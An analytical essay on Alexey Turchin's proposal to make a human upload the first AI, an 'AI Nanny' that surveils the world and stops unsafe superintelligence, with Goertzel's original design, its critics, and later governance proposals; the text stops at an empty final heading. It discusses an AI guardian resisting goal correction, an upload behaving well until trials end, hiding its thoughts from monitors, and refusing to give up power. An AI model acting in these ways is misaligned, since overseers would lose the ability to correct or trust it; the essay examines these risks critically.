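# Turchin's proposal of the first human upload as an AI Nanny

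## Goertzel's AI Nanny and the problem it was meant to solve

Alexey Turchin's working draft *First human upload as AI Nanny* proposes that the first advanced AI should be a human mind running on a computer, with the main job of monitoring the world and stopping anyone from building an unsafe superintelligence. Turchin took the idea of this role from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who in 2011 proposed an "AI Nanny", a machine somewhat smarter than people with worldwide powers of surveillance and enforcement. Turchin replaced the machine with a person, or a model of a person, mainly because a person already has human values.

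Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that humans do. A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field. Whole brain emulation is computer modeling of a particular brain in enough detail that the model thinks and behaves as that brain would. An upload is a person's mind running on a computer, normally through whole brain emulation. Nobody has uploaded a human yet.

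### Why one safe AI is not enough

Most proposals for AI safety concern a single system, and aim either to give it the right goals (alignment) or to confine it so that it can do little harm (boxing). *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem* (Turchin, Denkenberger and Green, 2019) calls these local solutions. Even if one laboratory solves alignment completely, a rival that ignores its method can still switch on an unsafe AI. A global solution has to cover every AI that anyone on Earth might build. A local solution can become global only with an added mechanism, such as a treaty that obliges everyone to use the method, or a first AI that becomes the only world power and stops all other AIs.

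Restraint has the same problem. Turchin grants in his companion paper, *Narrow AI nanny reaching strategic advantage via narrow AI*, that ordinary engineering standards would forbid building AGI, since nobody can prove it safe or test it in small steps. But if one laboratory abstains, others can still build it. No central authority exists to stop them, nobody can monitor every laboratory and individual, and he thinks the race between the United States and China makes cooperation unlikely.

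Turchin and colleagues sort the global solutions by how many AIs there will eventually be:

- **No AI.** Governments ban AGI, or restrict something scarce that it needs, such as chip factories, of which the article counts about 200. More violent versions involve destroying laboratories and electronics.
- **One AI.** The first powerful AI prevents the creation of any others.
- **Many AIs.** A net of AIs keeps its own members in check, roughly as an immune system keeps a cancerous cell from growing without limit.
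- **Humans inside AI.** People become part of the system through augmentation, brain interfaces or uploading.

The 2019 article rejects the "no AI" group as unethical, because people would forgo the benefits of AI, and as ineffective, because the pressure to build AI is too strong. In the "one AI" group, the first AI must stop its rivals. If it appeared in the United States, for example, it would have to stop a project in China. International law could treat that as an act of war, and a publicly known plan to do it might provoke a pre-emptive strike. Goertzel's Nanny belongs to the "one AI" group. Turchin's upload belongs there by its function and to the "humans inside AI" group by its construction, and the article mentions it under both.

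### What Goertzel designed

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, Goertzel (2011) worried about synthetic biology and nanotechnology as well as AI. He asked readers to imagine a few hundred brilliant, disaffected young people with scientific training joining forces with terrorists. The Singularity is futurists' term for the point at which machines smarter than people transform the world faster than anyone can foresee. Goertzel wanted to postpone it until humanity had worked out how to make it go well.

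Goertzel came to the idea of an AI Nanny "gradually and reluctantly", after finding fault with other futurists' proposals. Ray Kurzweil had proposed giving up only selected dangerous technologies, but Goertzel thought regulators moved too slowly to enforce this without something like a Nanny. Bill Joy and Bill McKibben wanted a much broader halt. Goertzel answered that if the United States stopped, China and Russia would take advantage of it rather than follow. Eliezer Yudkowsky's plan was to build "Friendly AI", a superintelligence that keeps human-friendly goals while it rewrites and improves itself. Goertzel liked the aim but said nobody had any idea how to achieve it.

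His Nanny has general intelligence "somewhat above the human level", which he glosses as perhaps as far above humans as humans are above apes. It draws on powerful surveillance systems, both online and in the physical world. It controls a very large force of robots and has connections to robot factories, self-driving cars and the automation systems of homes and buildings. Its architecture contains an explicit set of goals, and it chooses whichever actions it calculates will best achieve them. The built-in goals include:

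- a strong inhibition against modifying those goals;
- a strong inhibition against rapidly modifying its own general intelligence;
- a mandate to hand over the world, within 200 years, to an AI more intelligent than itself;
- a mandate to help abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity of common goods such as food, water, housing and computers;
- a mandate to prevent technologies that would threaten its ability to carry out its other goals;
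- a strong inhibition against actions that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew of them in advance;
- a mandate to stay open-minded when thoughtful people suggest that it is misinterpreting its goals.

The Nanny would police rival AIs only indirectly, through its mandate about threatening technologies. It must prevent a rival superintelligence because one could take control of the world from it. The same mandate covers an engineered plague, which would defeat the Nanny's goal of abolishing disease and involuntary death.

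Goertzel picked the word "nanny" because a nanny looks after children while they grow up and then leaves. He admits that 200 years is an arbitrary figure. If nobody has learned how to launch a good Singularity by then, people could restart the Nanny for another couple of centuries. If they learn how after only 20 years, he accepts that they would have to wait out the other 180, in good health and reasonable comfort. That answer fits poorly with his list, where the mandate to hand over control "within" 200 years seems to allow an earlier date.

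A year later, Goertzel (2012) presented the idea to philosophers in *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity*, as a reply to David Chalmers. Chalmers had suggested that if no Singularity occurs in the next few centuries, the most likely reason will be "motivational defeaters", meaning that humans or human-level AIs abandon the effort to create far more intelligent machines. A deliberately built Nanny would be one plausible way for that to happen. Goertzel describes two variants, one that delays the Singularity and one that prevents it permanently. His 2011 essay had argued only for the delay.

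### The five premises

Goertzel rests the case for trying to build a Nanny on five premises, which run in substance as follows:

1. Halting the exponential advance of technology is impracticable, even if one wanted to.
2. As technology advances, individuals and groups can do more and more damage with less intelligence and fewer resources.
3. As technology advances, humans become less and less able to monitor its development worldwide and forestall disasters.
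4. A Nanny is a significantly easier technical problem than an AI, or any other technology, that would predictably bring about a good Singularity.
5. A permanent or very long constraint on new technology is undesirable.

Premise 5 is a value judgement, and the others are empirical. Goertzel calls the empirical premises likely but not certain. He thinks recent social and technological trends strongly imply premises 1 to 3, and for premise 4 he appeals to what seems "commonsensical" given current science and engineering.

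Premises 1 to 3 are that the danger will grow and that people will not contain it unaided. They would support any strong guardian, including a safe superintelligence. Premise 4 is the reason to choose the Nanny over Friendly AI, and premise 5 is the reason the Nanny must eventually step down. Someone can therefore share all of Goertzel's alarm and still reject his conclusion by denying premise 4 alone, which is the main criticism of the Nanny.

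None of the five covers whether anyone can build a Nanny, which Goertzel treats as a separate question. In 2011 he guessed that a concerted effort, which he compared to the Manhattan Project, might produce one in a couple of decades.

### World government, misread goals and "Oops"

Goertzel says that an AI Nanny would "sort of" require a world government. Either one party would install it without permission, or the most powerful governments would have to cooperate far more closely than they do now. He finds both routes conceivable and expects cooperation to come more easily once leaders understand the risks. Turchin and colleagues are less hopeful. They think a world government is unlikely to form peacefully under present conditions, though it might follow a visible disaster, such as an AI-based computer virus that wrecked infrastructure in many countries. One country might also gain an overwhelming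 military advantage and impose a Nanny. But if that advantage came from a powerful AI, its makers would already have had to solve the safety problem that the Nanny was meant to give people more time to solve.

The builders might also secretly program the Nanny to obey only them. Goertzel answers that rivals who suspected this would probably capture and torture the builders for the password, which gives the builders a reason to refrain. He also recommends an open, international and democratic project. The deterrent looks weak, since a Nanny that secretly obeyed its builders could also protect them. The open project is the better answer, but it depends on international cooperation that is already in doubt.

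Goertzel concedes that the Nanny might misread its goals, because nobody can specify them precisely, and that a Nanny that resists changes to its goals will also resist corrections. His remedy is the mandate to be open-minded about whether it has misinterpreted its goals, though he admits that it might misinterpret this mandate too. He adds that people should get a sense of how such a system behaves before giving it much power, and that they should compare it with the alternatives, not with perfect safety.

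Someone might notice a fatal flaw shortly after the launch, when nobody can undo the mistake. Goertzel's whole reply is "Oops," which is honest. The problem is inherent in the design, because the inhibition against changing goals protects the Nanny from drifting into tyranny or falling to a hostile takeover, but it protects the designers' errors from correction equally well.

Goertzel is more confident that the Nanny would not turn on people of its own accord. He argues that the saying that power corrupts describes human psychology, not intelligent systems in general. If so, it is a reason against giving the role to a human. Critics had also cited Steve Omohundro's paper on "basic AI drives", which argued that AIs with almost any goal will tend to seek resources and protect themselves. Goertzel calls this argument mainly evolutionary and says it applies to an AI competing with rough equals,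 which the Nanny would not have. This seems to miss part of Omohundro's point, because more resources help with most goals even without competitors, and the Nanny's goals are very large.

### Is a Nanny really the easier problem?

The main criticism comes from Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon's 2012 paper *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*. Muehlhauser was then head of the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that studied AGI safety. According to Turchin and colleagues, the paper objects that making a Nanny safe would require solving almost all the safety problems of a self-improving AI. If so, premise 4 fails, because people could not safely build the Nanny until they had nearly finished the work it was meant to give them time for.

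Turchin attributes this criticism to "Bensinger at al" in the abstract of his draft and in the same abstract on the PhilArchive record of *First human upload as AI Nanny* (2019), but his reference list contains nothing by that name. He almost certainly meant Muehlhauser and Salamon's paper. In *Narrow AI nanny reaching strategic advantage via narrow AI*, he makes the same point in nearly the same place and cites Muehlhauser and Salamon, as he does again in the 2019 article with Denkenberger and Green. He also remarks in the draft that the explanation is "smaller than expected", which fits the single paragraph that Muehlhauser and Salamon give to the Nanny.

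A harsher version of this objection appeared within weeks of Goertzel's essay. Commenting on a link post by Althaus (2011), *LINK*, Vladimir Nesov wrote that a Nanny seemed even harder than Friendly AI. He argued that the usual arguments apply to it with similar strength, and that its makers must also get it to carry out one specific wish. Goertzel had already rejected the claim that a Nanny is harder as "wholly implausible". He wrote that keeping goals intact through radical self-modification raises thorny philosophical and technical problems, and that anyone who creates something massively more intelligent than themselves faces almost surely irreducible uncertainty. He considered a Nanny, by contrast, "merely" a very difficult, very large science and engineering project.

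Goertzel has a point that if a machine does not rewrite itself, its makers do not have to prove that its goals will survive thousands of rewrites. But a ban on self-improvement leaves other central problems of safe superintelligence unsolved. To avoid actions that a strong majority would oppose, the Nanny must predict what billions of people would object to and give weight to those objections. It must also distinguish sincere warnings that it has misread its goals from attempts to manipulate it. Its makers must get all this right before launch, even though the machine will be more intelligent than they are.

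Some of Goertzel's other remarks from this period also weaken his case. The Nanny is supposed to act on explicit goals and hold to them for two centuries. Yet in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012), he doubted that a highly intelligent real-world system could be driven strictly by explicit goals, and suspected that such systems would naturally drift away from some goals and towards others. He was talking about absurd goals, such as turning every molecule into an image of Mickey Mouse, and he might reply that a Nanny's goals would be more durable. He also acknowledged that he had offered no rigorous argument for his suspicion. In the same exchange he called Muehlhauser and Salamon's paper "mainly agreeable". In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) thought it unlikely that any method could guarantee a friendly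 AGI, and looked for ways to improve the odds without throttling AGI development. By that standard, building a Nanny would also be a gamble, with no second attempt if it failed.

Goertzel gives conflicting accounts of how intelligent the Nanny has to be. He describes it as only mildly superhuman when he argues that people can build it, but when someone asks how it would recognise and stop a technology smarter than itself, he compares it to a highly intelligent person supervising a room full of chimps. A Nanny that much smarter than humans could police them easily, but they would find it very hard to control. Turchin takes the comparison with apes at face value and concludes that Goertzel's Nanny is a superintelligence after all, with the control problems of one.

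Turchin and colleagues consider a weaker guardian as a way out. They describe four levels of Nanny: a surveillance network that has little intelligence and only enforces a ban on self-improving systems; a large AI that relies more on stored knowledge and models than on reasoning; a police force of narrow AIs, each built for limited tasks; and Goertzel's highly intelligent machine. Goertzel's is the only version they say brings exactly the same problems as controlling any other strong AI. They suggest there may be a "Goldilocks' path" somewhere below that level, with a system strong enough to control dangerous research and weak enough for people to control. One of their candidates, which they place beside the knowledge-based AI, is an uploaded human running faster than ordinary people, an "AI king" whose main mission is to prevent the creation of other AIs.

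## Turchin's argument for a human guardian

Turchin's draft, *First human upload as AI Nanny*, is unfinished. In the introduction he announces a fifth section on gaining a decisive advantage through narrow AI, but the section numbers jump from 4 to 7. He seems to have moved that material into his companion paper on narrow AI. The draft's entry in PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, dates from 19 February 2019, while the companion paper cites the draft as from 2017. The available version must be later than 2017, since it mentions a prize that Nectome's brain-preservation technique won in 2018. Turchin was still suggesting an uploaded guardian in comments on the forum LessWrong in 2023.

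The argument is scattered over the draft. Put in order, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody can see how to build a safe self-improving superintelligence, and an unsafe one is "looming".
2. Only another AI, able to monitor and control every place in the world, can prevent it.
3. That AI must not itself be a superintelligence, or its makers will face the same control problem again.
4. Alignment is hard because it concerns the relation between two agents with very different abilities and natures.
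5. An uploaded human is not a separate kind of agent from humans, so an upload avoids the difficulty.

Therefore the first advanced AI should be an upload, with the job of preventing the others.

Turchin assumes premise 1. He calls the article pessimistic and doesn't prove that alignment is impossible, so a reader who expects researchers to solve alignment has little reason to follow the rest of the argument. In premise 3, he turns the main criticism of Goertzel's Nanny into a design requirement. Premises 4 and 5 are his reason for wanting a human guardian.

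### One agent instead of two

Turchin lists seven difficulties of alignment, and thinks they all arise because one agent is trying to direct another:

- Values take different forms in humans and in AIs, and nobody knows what form they take in humans.
- People have many values, so an AI that follows one command literally can violate the rest.
- A command that is safe at one level of ability may be dangerous at a higher level or on a larger scale.
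- Human values depend on common sense, and can be dangerous without it.
- An AI should not have every human value. His example is sexual desire.
- It is not enough for an AI's values to run parallel to human ones, because it should also be under human control.
- Nobody knows which subset of human values to install.

An upload would help with some of these problems. Its makers could copy a person's values without knowing how the brain stores them. The copy would also keep the person's common sense, so it would be unlikely to carry out an order in a way that the person who gave it would find absurd. But it would have every other trait of the original too, including the ones Turchin wants to leave out, so its makers would have to choose a suitable person rather than a subset of values. Someone whose values are harmless in private life may still be dangerous when policing the planet.

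Using an upload does not help with control, because the people who build and switch on the upload are still separate from it. Premise 5 is therefore only half true. An upload removes much of the work of translating human values for a machine, but its makers still have to keep a powerful agent answerable to weaker ones. Because an upload has a creator, it still has what Turchin calls the "two-agents' problem". He half concedes this in his discussion of brain implants, where he says that a person who upgrades himself avoids the problem because there is no creator and no creation.

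### "Exist and non-exist simultaneously"

Turchin argues that only AI can stop dangerous AI, but that nobody can make AI safe. AI must therefore "exist and non-exist simultaneously". He takes this approach from TRIZ, the engineer Genrich Altshuller's method for inventors, in which one states a problem as a contradiction and looks for a design that satisfies both sides.

Turchin's solution is to leave out one ingredient of artificial general intelligence, and in the companion paper he describes three ways to do this. Without agency, the AI becomes an extension of a human user, as with a brain implant. Without the "artificial" part, it is an upload. Without general intelligence, it is a narrow system that gets its power from large amounts of data.

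This is a useful way to search for designs, but it can make the contradiction seem more like a matter of wording than it is. Removing part of a design helps only if what remains can still stop every dangerous project on Earth. Turchin also finds a contradiction in using a human upload, which the design needs but should also avoid, because a real person brings jealousy, anger and ambition into the machine. He spends much of the rest of the draft trying to keep the human upload while avoiding these faults.

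### What a human would bring to the job

Turchin claims that an upload would have several advantages besides human values and a grasp of context. People know how humans typically fail and have experience dealing with such failures. Brains tolerate damage, compensating for dead neurons and even small strokes, so small errors in the copy might not be disastrous. If biological humans died out, an upload would continue humanity in some form.

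Turchin's best argument is that an upload could be tested and corrected. It would not, as he puts it, kill everybody immediately after it first starts, so its makers could find most of its problems in trials and fix them. He expects every error in other designs for advanced AI to be fatal. This difference is real, but the testers would hold all the power during the trials, and an ambitious person who knew about the trials could behave well until they were over.

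Turchin also says that an upload cannot hide its thoughts, because they take the form of an inner dialogue that others can record. He gives no method for reading this dialogue off a simulated brain, and people do not put all their motives into words, even to themselves. He lists the objection that the goals of a brain-like AI may be unknown to outside observers "and even to itself", and replies that a human mind can understand its own goals and rules, which assumes a good deal of self-knowledge.

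Turchin's claim about self-improvement is stronger. He estimates that an upload would be about 10<sup>15</sup> bytes of messy code, while its working memory would be no larger than a human's, so it could not hold enough of its own design in mind to rewrite it. He thinks speeding it up or giving it the equivalent of stimulant drugs would bring only marginal gains, which its makers could measure and reverse.

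In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with the researcher Carl Shulman, Salamon agrees that the brain resembles "spaghetti code" but argues that experimenters could improve uploads without understanding them. Evolution improved brains by trying variations, and experimenters could do the same with uploads, then copy any version that worked. Turchin acknowledges this possibility and says the Nanny would stop anyone from trying it with other uploads. For the Nanny itself, he relies on sealing its contents against reverse engineering and on other methods of confinement.

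### The volunteer, the council and the scaffold

Turchin does not want to scan whoever happens to have donated a brain to science, who would probably be an old man. He proposes a very large project to prepare one suitable person, which would go roughly like this:

1. A volunteer spends years studying moral philosophy, science, programming and AI safety, and takes tests of performance.
2. The volunteer must be selfless and "copy-positive", meaning content that many copies of them will exist and that operators will often restart them.
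3. Doctors end the volunteer's biological life, and technicians scan the brain as soon as possible.
4. The project tests the resulting upload and may reject it.
5. If it passes, it becomes the first and only AI. It works as the Nanny and also on other tasks, such as curing aging.

Shulman (2012) likewise wrote in *Could we use untrustworthy human brain emulations to make trustworthy ones?* that it would be reassuring if the first widely used emulations were mentally stable, humane and loyal to the existing order or to the human population. Turchin admits that he knows of no suitable candidate, and he warns that someone who appears ideal may be a psychopath who is good at appearing that way. A stricter selection process would not remove this danger if it mainly rewarded people for appearing ideal.

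Turchin would prefer an "AI-council" of different minds to a single "AI-president", but he also says that humans are used to being governed by one person, and that one volunteer working in many copies may be enough. A council would protect against failure very differently from a group of copies, because its members could notice one another's errors and resist a colleague who wanted to seize control. Copies of one person would share that person's blind spots, and if the original were a disguised psychopath, every copy would be one too.

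To handle the remaining faults, Turchin proposes running narrow AI programs around the upload. They would record its stream of thought, for safety and as a backup, and monitor it for mental illness. They would reward useful behaviour, block unauthorised access and copying, and connect the upload to databases and other software. They would also regulate its emotions to prevent, for example, attacks of anger. Turchin would keep some emotion because he thinks an upload without any would no longer be human.

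The scaffold brings back the second agent, because whoever sets the rewards and the permitted level of anger has great influence over what the guardian does. Turchin does not say who that should be. The scaffold is a weak restraint if the upload controls it. If a government controls it, the guardian serves that government, whatever values the volunteer had.

Salamon and Shulman had proposed a different role for uploads. In Salamon's talk, uploads are safety researchers who gain time by thinking fast. If the leader in an arms race is four years ahead and its uploads run a thousand times faster than people, they have four thousand years of working time to carefully design safety measures. In *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, Salamon adds that many copies of fast uploads could monitor later, less humanlike AIs. These monitors resemble Turchin's guardian, but they would supervise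 AI development, while his guardian would forbid it. Salamon says in the talk that emulation is not a stable state and ends either in AGI or "somehow" in a stable cessation of research, which is the outcome Turchin's plan tries to bring about.

### The ethics of using a person

The plan requires a healthy person to die. Turchin expects Western society to refuse, and suggests that a country such as China might allow it. He thinks its organisers could present it as a first journey into the unknown, like the flights of astronauts who risked their lives. The volunteer might gain immortality, "some form of global power" and either eternal fame or eternal hatred. The risks are that the scan fails to recreate the volunteer's personality, that personal identity does not survive the process, and that the upload fails its tests and never becomes the AI Nanny.

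The astronaut analogy is weak on the most important point, the risk of death. An astronaut accepts some chance of dying but expects to come home. The volunteer's body certainly dies, and whether anybody survives depends on an unsettled philosophical question about personal identity. The volunteer is dead if the upload is not conscious, while a conscious upload would have to live through what comes next. In one scenario, Turchin imagines a military project choosing its first upload from people who are already terminally ill. That would weaken the objection that uploading kills the volunteer, but it would leave far fewer candidates for a post that needs years of preparation.

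The other objection is that the upload might live as a slave. Turchin lists "enslaving a human being in the computer simulation" among the problems but gives no reply to it, although he replies to most of the others. He also notes that uploads may feel like prisoners or slaves, and that most humans would not want someone to switch them off when a task is finished. The volunteer's consent does not settle this, because the copy, not the person who signed the agreement, would have to keep it for a thousand subjective years and could not resign if it changed its mind. The copy's continued willingness would also prove little if the scaffold adjusts its moods and rewards it for useful work.

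Salamon said in her talk that operators could test uploads, restart them from the beginning and place them in tightly controlled roles. She compared this to a panopticon, a prison designed for constant observation, and allowed that moral objections might prevent it. A commenter on the LessWrong post *A world of competing human emulations* argued that governments would not reliably protect emulations on private servers, because emulations, unlike citizens, cannot threaten to rise up. Turchin's guardian would be a captive with worldwide power. A tighter scaffold would make it safer for everyone else but make its treatment harder to justify.

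### The substitutes Turchin prefers

Turchin concludes that the most plausible human-based Nanny is either a functional model of a human mind or a group of people equipped with narrow AI, rather than the scanned human his title suggests. He says uploading technology lags too far behind other AI, and AI inspired by neuroscience might acquire the brain's intelligence without its values. In the draft he adds that the group would probably work inside a government body like the US National Security Agency, but the PhilPapers abstract does not include that clause.

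A functional model consists of blocks connected like the regions of a brain. Each block must produce the right outputs from its inputs, but engineers can design its internals freely. A block that replaces the hippocampus, a region important for memory, could use any machine-learning method that performs well. Turchin expects robot makers to fund much of this work, because a household robot also has to understand language, grasp its situation and obey commands safely. He thinks the main danger is that a model that is too simple and effective would be the universal AI that the Nanny is meant to prevent.

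To make the model resemble a particular person, Turchin suggests sideloading, or adjusting a general model until it behaves as that person does. He did not know how to give it a lifetime of memories without repeating the person's education. He has since made a sideload of himself by loading personal facts and instructions into a large language model. He says it is limited by incomplete personal data and prompt length, but considers sideloads already usable in AI safety research. In his paper on the method, he says a sideload is neither a copy nor an upload, and raises problems of consent, ownership and misuse. The volunteer does not have to die to make such a model, but it lacks the direct copying that was supposed to preserve the volunteer's values.

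The equipped group would have a global surveillance system, powerful data analysis software and an efficient way to divide work. In the companion paper, the secret service of a nuclear power gains a large lead through narrow AI and uses it to impose worldwide monitoring. Turchin says he does not recommend this and warns that it could cause a world war or a totalitarian world government. He would prefer countries to form a committee on global risks through the United Nations. In the draft, he calls the upload better but technically harder, and the secret service more realistic but less moral.

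His conclusion further weakens the case for the upload. He writes that the upload route may be much safer "if we have a lot of time", and that one way to get the time is "AI police and other drastic control measures". But the upload was supposed to be the AI police, so the argument is circular. The companion paper avoids this by putting the narrow Nanny first and treating the upload as something that might become possible later, when the world is already under control.

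### Could human institutions do it instead?

If people without an AI guardian can stop a dangerous project, premise 2 is false and nobody has to become the Nanny. Deterrence might be one way to do this. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that a state trying to dominate the world through AI must expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. The rivals would begin with espionage and hidden interference in training, and could escalate to open cyberattacks or, in the extreme, strikes on data centres. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls the resulting stalemate Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after nuclear mutual assured destruction, and suggests it could postpone superintelligence without a treaty. It proposes controls on AI chips to deal with terrorists, whom such threats might not deter.

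The same threat would hang over Turchin's own plan, since a national project to build a world guardian is also a bid for monopoly.

Deterrence and chip controls have weaknesses too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, prefer deterrence to a race, but warn that if AI projects became well protected against cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, so rivals may misjudge who is ahead. Chip controls work only as long as dangerous AI needs many chips.

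A treaty would be less violent. Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary moratorium because armies want the dangerous capabilities and nobody can yet verify that others have stopped. Turchin's reasons are similar. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) partly answers them with a mathematical model of rival superpowers, in which a mutual halt can serve each state's own interest. This becomes more likely the worse states think losing control of AI would be. Verification remains a practical obstacle. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute) has proposed a mutual halt in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues. The agreement would stop dangerous advances and leave people free to use present-day AI.

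The proposals that gathered support in 2026 are milder. Willison (2026) reported that 1,324 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government in July to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", which implies that the tools are not ready. In September six AI companies signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight, but it is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In November Amodei (2026), who heads the AI company Anthropic, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing laws that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies. The laws would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AIs build better AIs without human involvement.

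None of this yet binds every developer in the world, so Turchin can fairly say that human institutions have not solved the problem. But his premise is that they cannot, a much stronger claim that he does too little to support. He may be right that monitoring will need AI. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI inspectors could one day check a rival's project without revealing its secrets. But such an inspector would be a tool used by governments, and it would need neither a human mind nor power over the world.

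Pacing would not satisfy Turchin, because it slows progress toward superintelligence without forbidding it. Amodei considers a halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build superintelligence first and partly because he believes people can build AI safely. If he is right about safety, premise 1 is false and a permanent guardian is unnecessary. But if premise 1 is true, a slower pace only delays the disaster, unless governments use the time to agree on a ban.

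## Would an uploaded guardian keep human values?

Turchin prefers an upload to other guardians mainly because it "has human values". One participant in the forum discussion *How much would it cost and how useful would an upload be?* goes further, saying that an emulation that behaves like a human is "aligned by definition". Another replies that emulation errors, thousands of years of lived experience and performance patches would turn it into an artificial superintelligence.

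Turchin's claim can fail in four ways. The project might choose a person who has the wrong values from the start. It might also copy the right person badly, the pressures of the job might change the guardian, or people might change it on purpose. The last three can cause value drift, in which a mind's values move over time away from those for which its makers chose it.

### The wrong person

Dearnaley (2023), in *3. Uploading*, says that people who assume an upload is aligned confuse having human desires with caring about what other humans desire. Stalin had human desires, but he was not well aligned with the citizens of Russia. Dearnaley adds that if humans were aligned with one another, they would never have bothered with locks or law enforcement. He thinks a truly aligned agent would have no self-interest, and even very good parents have some.

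That standard may be too strict for Turchin's purpose. His guardian has to prevent one kind of disaster and otherwise leave people alone, which a decent person with ordinary selfish wishes might manage. But the guardian would have the power to do much more, and nobody could stop it.

The LessWrong post *Alignment as uploading with more steps* (2025) defends uploading as a route to alignment, but it offers Turchin little support because its claims concern only how an upload would treat its own original. According to the post, a typical emulation would care at least a little about the person it came from, and for some people, though not all, it could act almost perfectly on that person's behalf. The post rejects the idea of shared "human values" and aims only to align each AI with one individual. A guardian perfectly faithful to the volunteer would still leave everyone else under the volunteer's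 rule.

A commenter on the post gave examples of people whose faithful copies would be dangerous. One was a charming chief executive who seemed to place no moral value on other people. Others were the commenter's distant ancestors, who already had freedom of worship but left to build communities where nobody was allowed to disagree. The commenter considered an AI with such values as great a threat as Skynet, the murderous AI in the *Terminator* films. The post's author replied that the plan was to upload more than ten people, and eventually perhaps everyone, so that the others could band together against any sociopaths. This answer could work for Turchin's council if its members had separate power, but it does not work for a single upload.

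Turchin relies on choosing someone whose values are known. He admits that the search could suffer from a "winner's curse", in which the candidate who looks best is unusually likely to be one the tests overrate. Suppose that 10,000 people apply and 100 of them are skilled manipulators. If 90 of the manipulators pass every test, but only one in a hundred honest applicants does, the finalists will be 99 honest people and 90 manipulators, so almost half of the finalists will be manipulators.

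An honest winner might also be unrepresentative. Another commenter on *Alignment as uploading with more steps* pointed out that a project selecting people for philosophical competence would end up with a far higher share of atheists than the general population, and that many people would oppose it for that reason. Turchin wants a volunteer with extensive training in moral philosophy, so he would face the same opposition.

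### A faulty copy

Neurons respond to one another's signals within milliseconds. Experience strengthens or weakens the connections between them over minutes and hours, and some connections form or disappear over days and weeks. Learning and lasting memory depend on the biological rules that govern these changes, called update rules. A copy with frozen connections might behave like the original for a few seconds or minutes, but it could not learn anything new, so a guardian that has to follow events for years needs working update rules.

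Neuroscientists understand the fast signals fairly well but the update rules poorly. To work out the rules, they would need to watch individual connections change over hours or days in an intact brain. The methods with high enough resolution destroy the tissue, so they give only one snapshot.

Small errors in an upload's update rules could matter a great deal. SSRI antidepressants alter how people process emotions, anti-anxiety benzodiazepines impair memory formation, and changing a single amino acid in the enzyme COMT measurably affects cognitive style. Sceptics of emulation have therefore argued that slightly wrong update rules would affect an upload like chronic exposure to a drug. The upload would be coherent and recognisable, but its learning, emotional control and personality would differ from the original's. Wrong rules might even push it into states that no biological brain can reach.

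This weakens Turchin's argument that small copying errors may be harmless because brains survive dead neurons and minor strokes. People who lose a lot of brain tissue can often still think and speak, but that is evidence about the fast signals, not the update rules. The comparison with drugs does not show that the upload would become wicked, since many people take antidepressants for years and remain as decent as they were. But nobody would have chosen the effects of the copying errors or their strength, and the guardian would live with them for centuries.

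Turchin raises a similar objection, that something 90 percent like a human value may not be a human value but something uncannily similar. He replies that the makers could test the upload and compensate. He also warns that small tweaks could completely unbalance an upload, much as stimulant drugs can unbalance a person, but he does not answer this concern. Testers would need to know how close to the original is close enough. The McGovern Institute, a brain research centre at MIT, quotes a researcher named Brown, who says scientists have no consensus on what "good enough" means. Brown also warns that people could hand over their agency to a model that is not really them.

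### What the job would do to a good person

Goertzel defends his AI Nanny by arguing that power corrupts humans, not intelligent systems in general. This argument counts against using a human upload as the guardian. He adds that human beings "are not architected as rational, goal-oriented systems", even though some aspire to be.

Turchin accepts most of the facts behind this objection. He writes that humans tend to abuse power and become corrupted or addicted to pleasure, that their moods fluctuate, and that they think of revolt and treason. An upload without a body or friends might become mentally ill. He also writes that people can become maniacal about almost anything, and that such maniacs are limited mostly by their lack of resources. A guardian with control over the world would not lack resources.

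Speed would make the isolation worse. If the guardian thinks five times as fast as people do, a ten-minute conversation with a human takes it 50 subjective minutes, most of them spent waiting. A commenter on *Alignment as uploading with more steps* said that his own values had changed in ten years, so he expected a much faster copy of himself to diverge quickly. The author answered that people usually endorse changes in their values. The commenter thought this was mostly a tautology, because the person approving of the new values already holds them. The commenter is right, and in any case the guardian's approval of its own development would do little to reassure the people under its control.

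An uploaded guardian might also refuse to give up power. Goertzel's Nanny is supposed to hand over control of the world within 200 years, but Dearnaley observes that dictators almost never retire, because they have made too many enemies to do so safely. A guardian that had spent two centuries shutting down laboratories would also have many enemies. Dearnaley concedes that autocrats may be a biased sample of humanity, and a volunteer chosen for selflessness might do better than most of them. But nobody has ever had this much power for this long, so there is no good evidence about how such a person would behave.

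Turchin replies that humans do not behave badly by default, and that human minds can treat rules as laws. But people developed this default while living among equals who could punish them, and the guardian would have no equals.

Goertzel also expected that builders could turn an AGI with explicit goals, such as OpenCog, MicroPsi or LIDA, into a Nanny without much trouble. He thought this might be harder with a close emulation of the human brain if its designers understood its internal workings poorly. Turchin quotes the remark and answers that people know the human brain much better than any other AI, "as no other exist", and can test it extensively. This answer is outdated because other AIs now exist, and their makers can read every number inside them, although they do not fully understand what the numbers mean. Goertzel's doubt does not apply to all of Turchin's proposals. Turchin gives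 LIDA as an example of a functional model of the brain, so his functional model, unlike a scanned upload, could have explicit goals.

### Changes made on purpose

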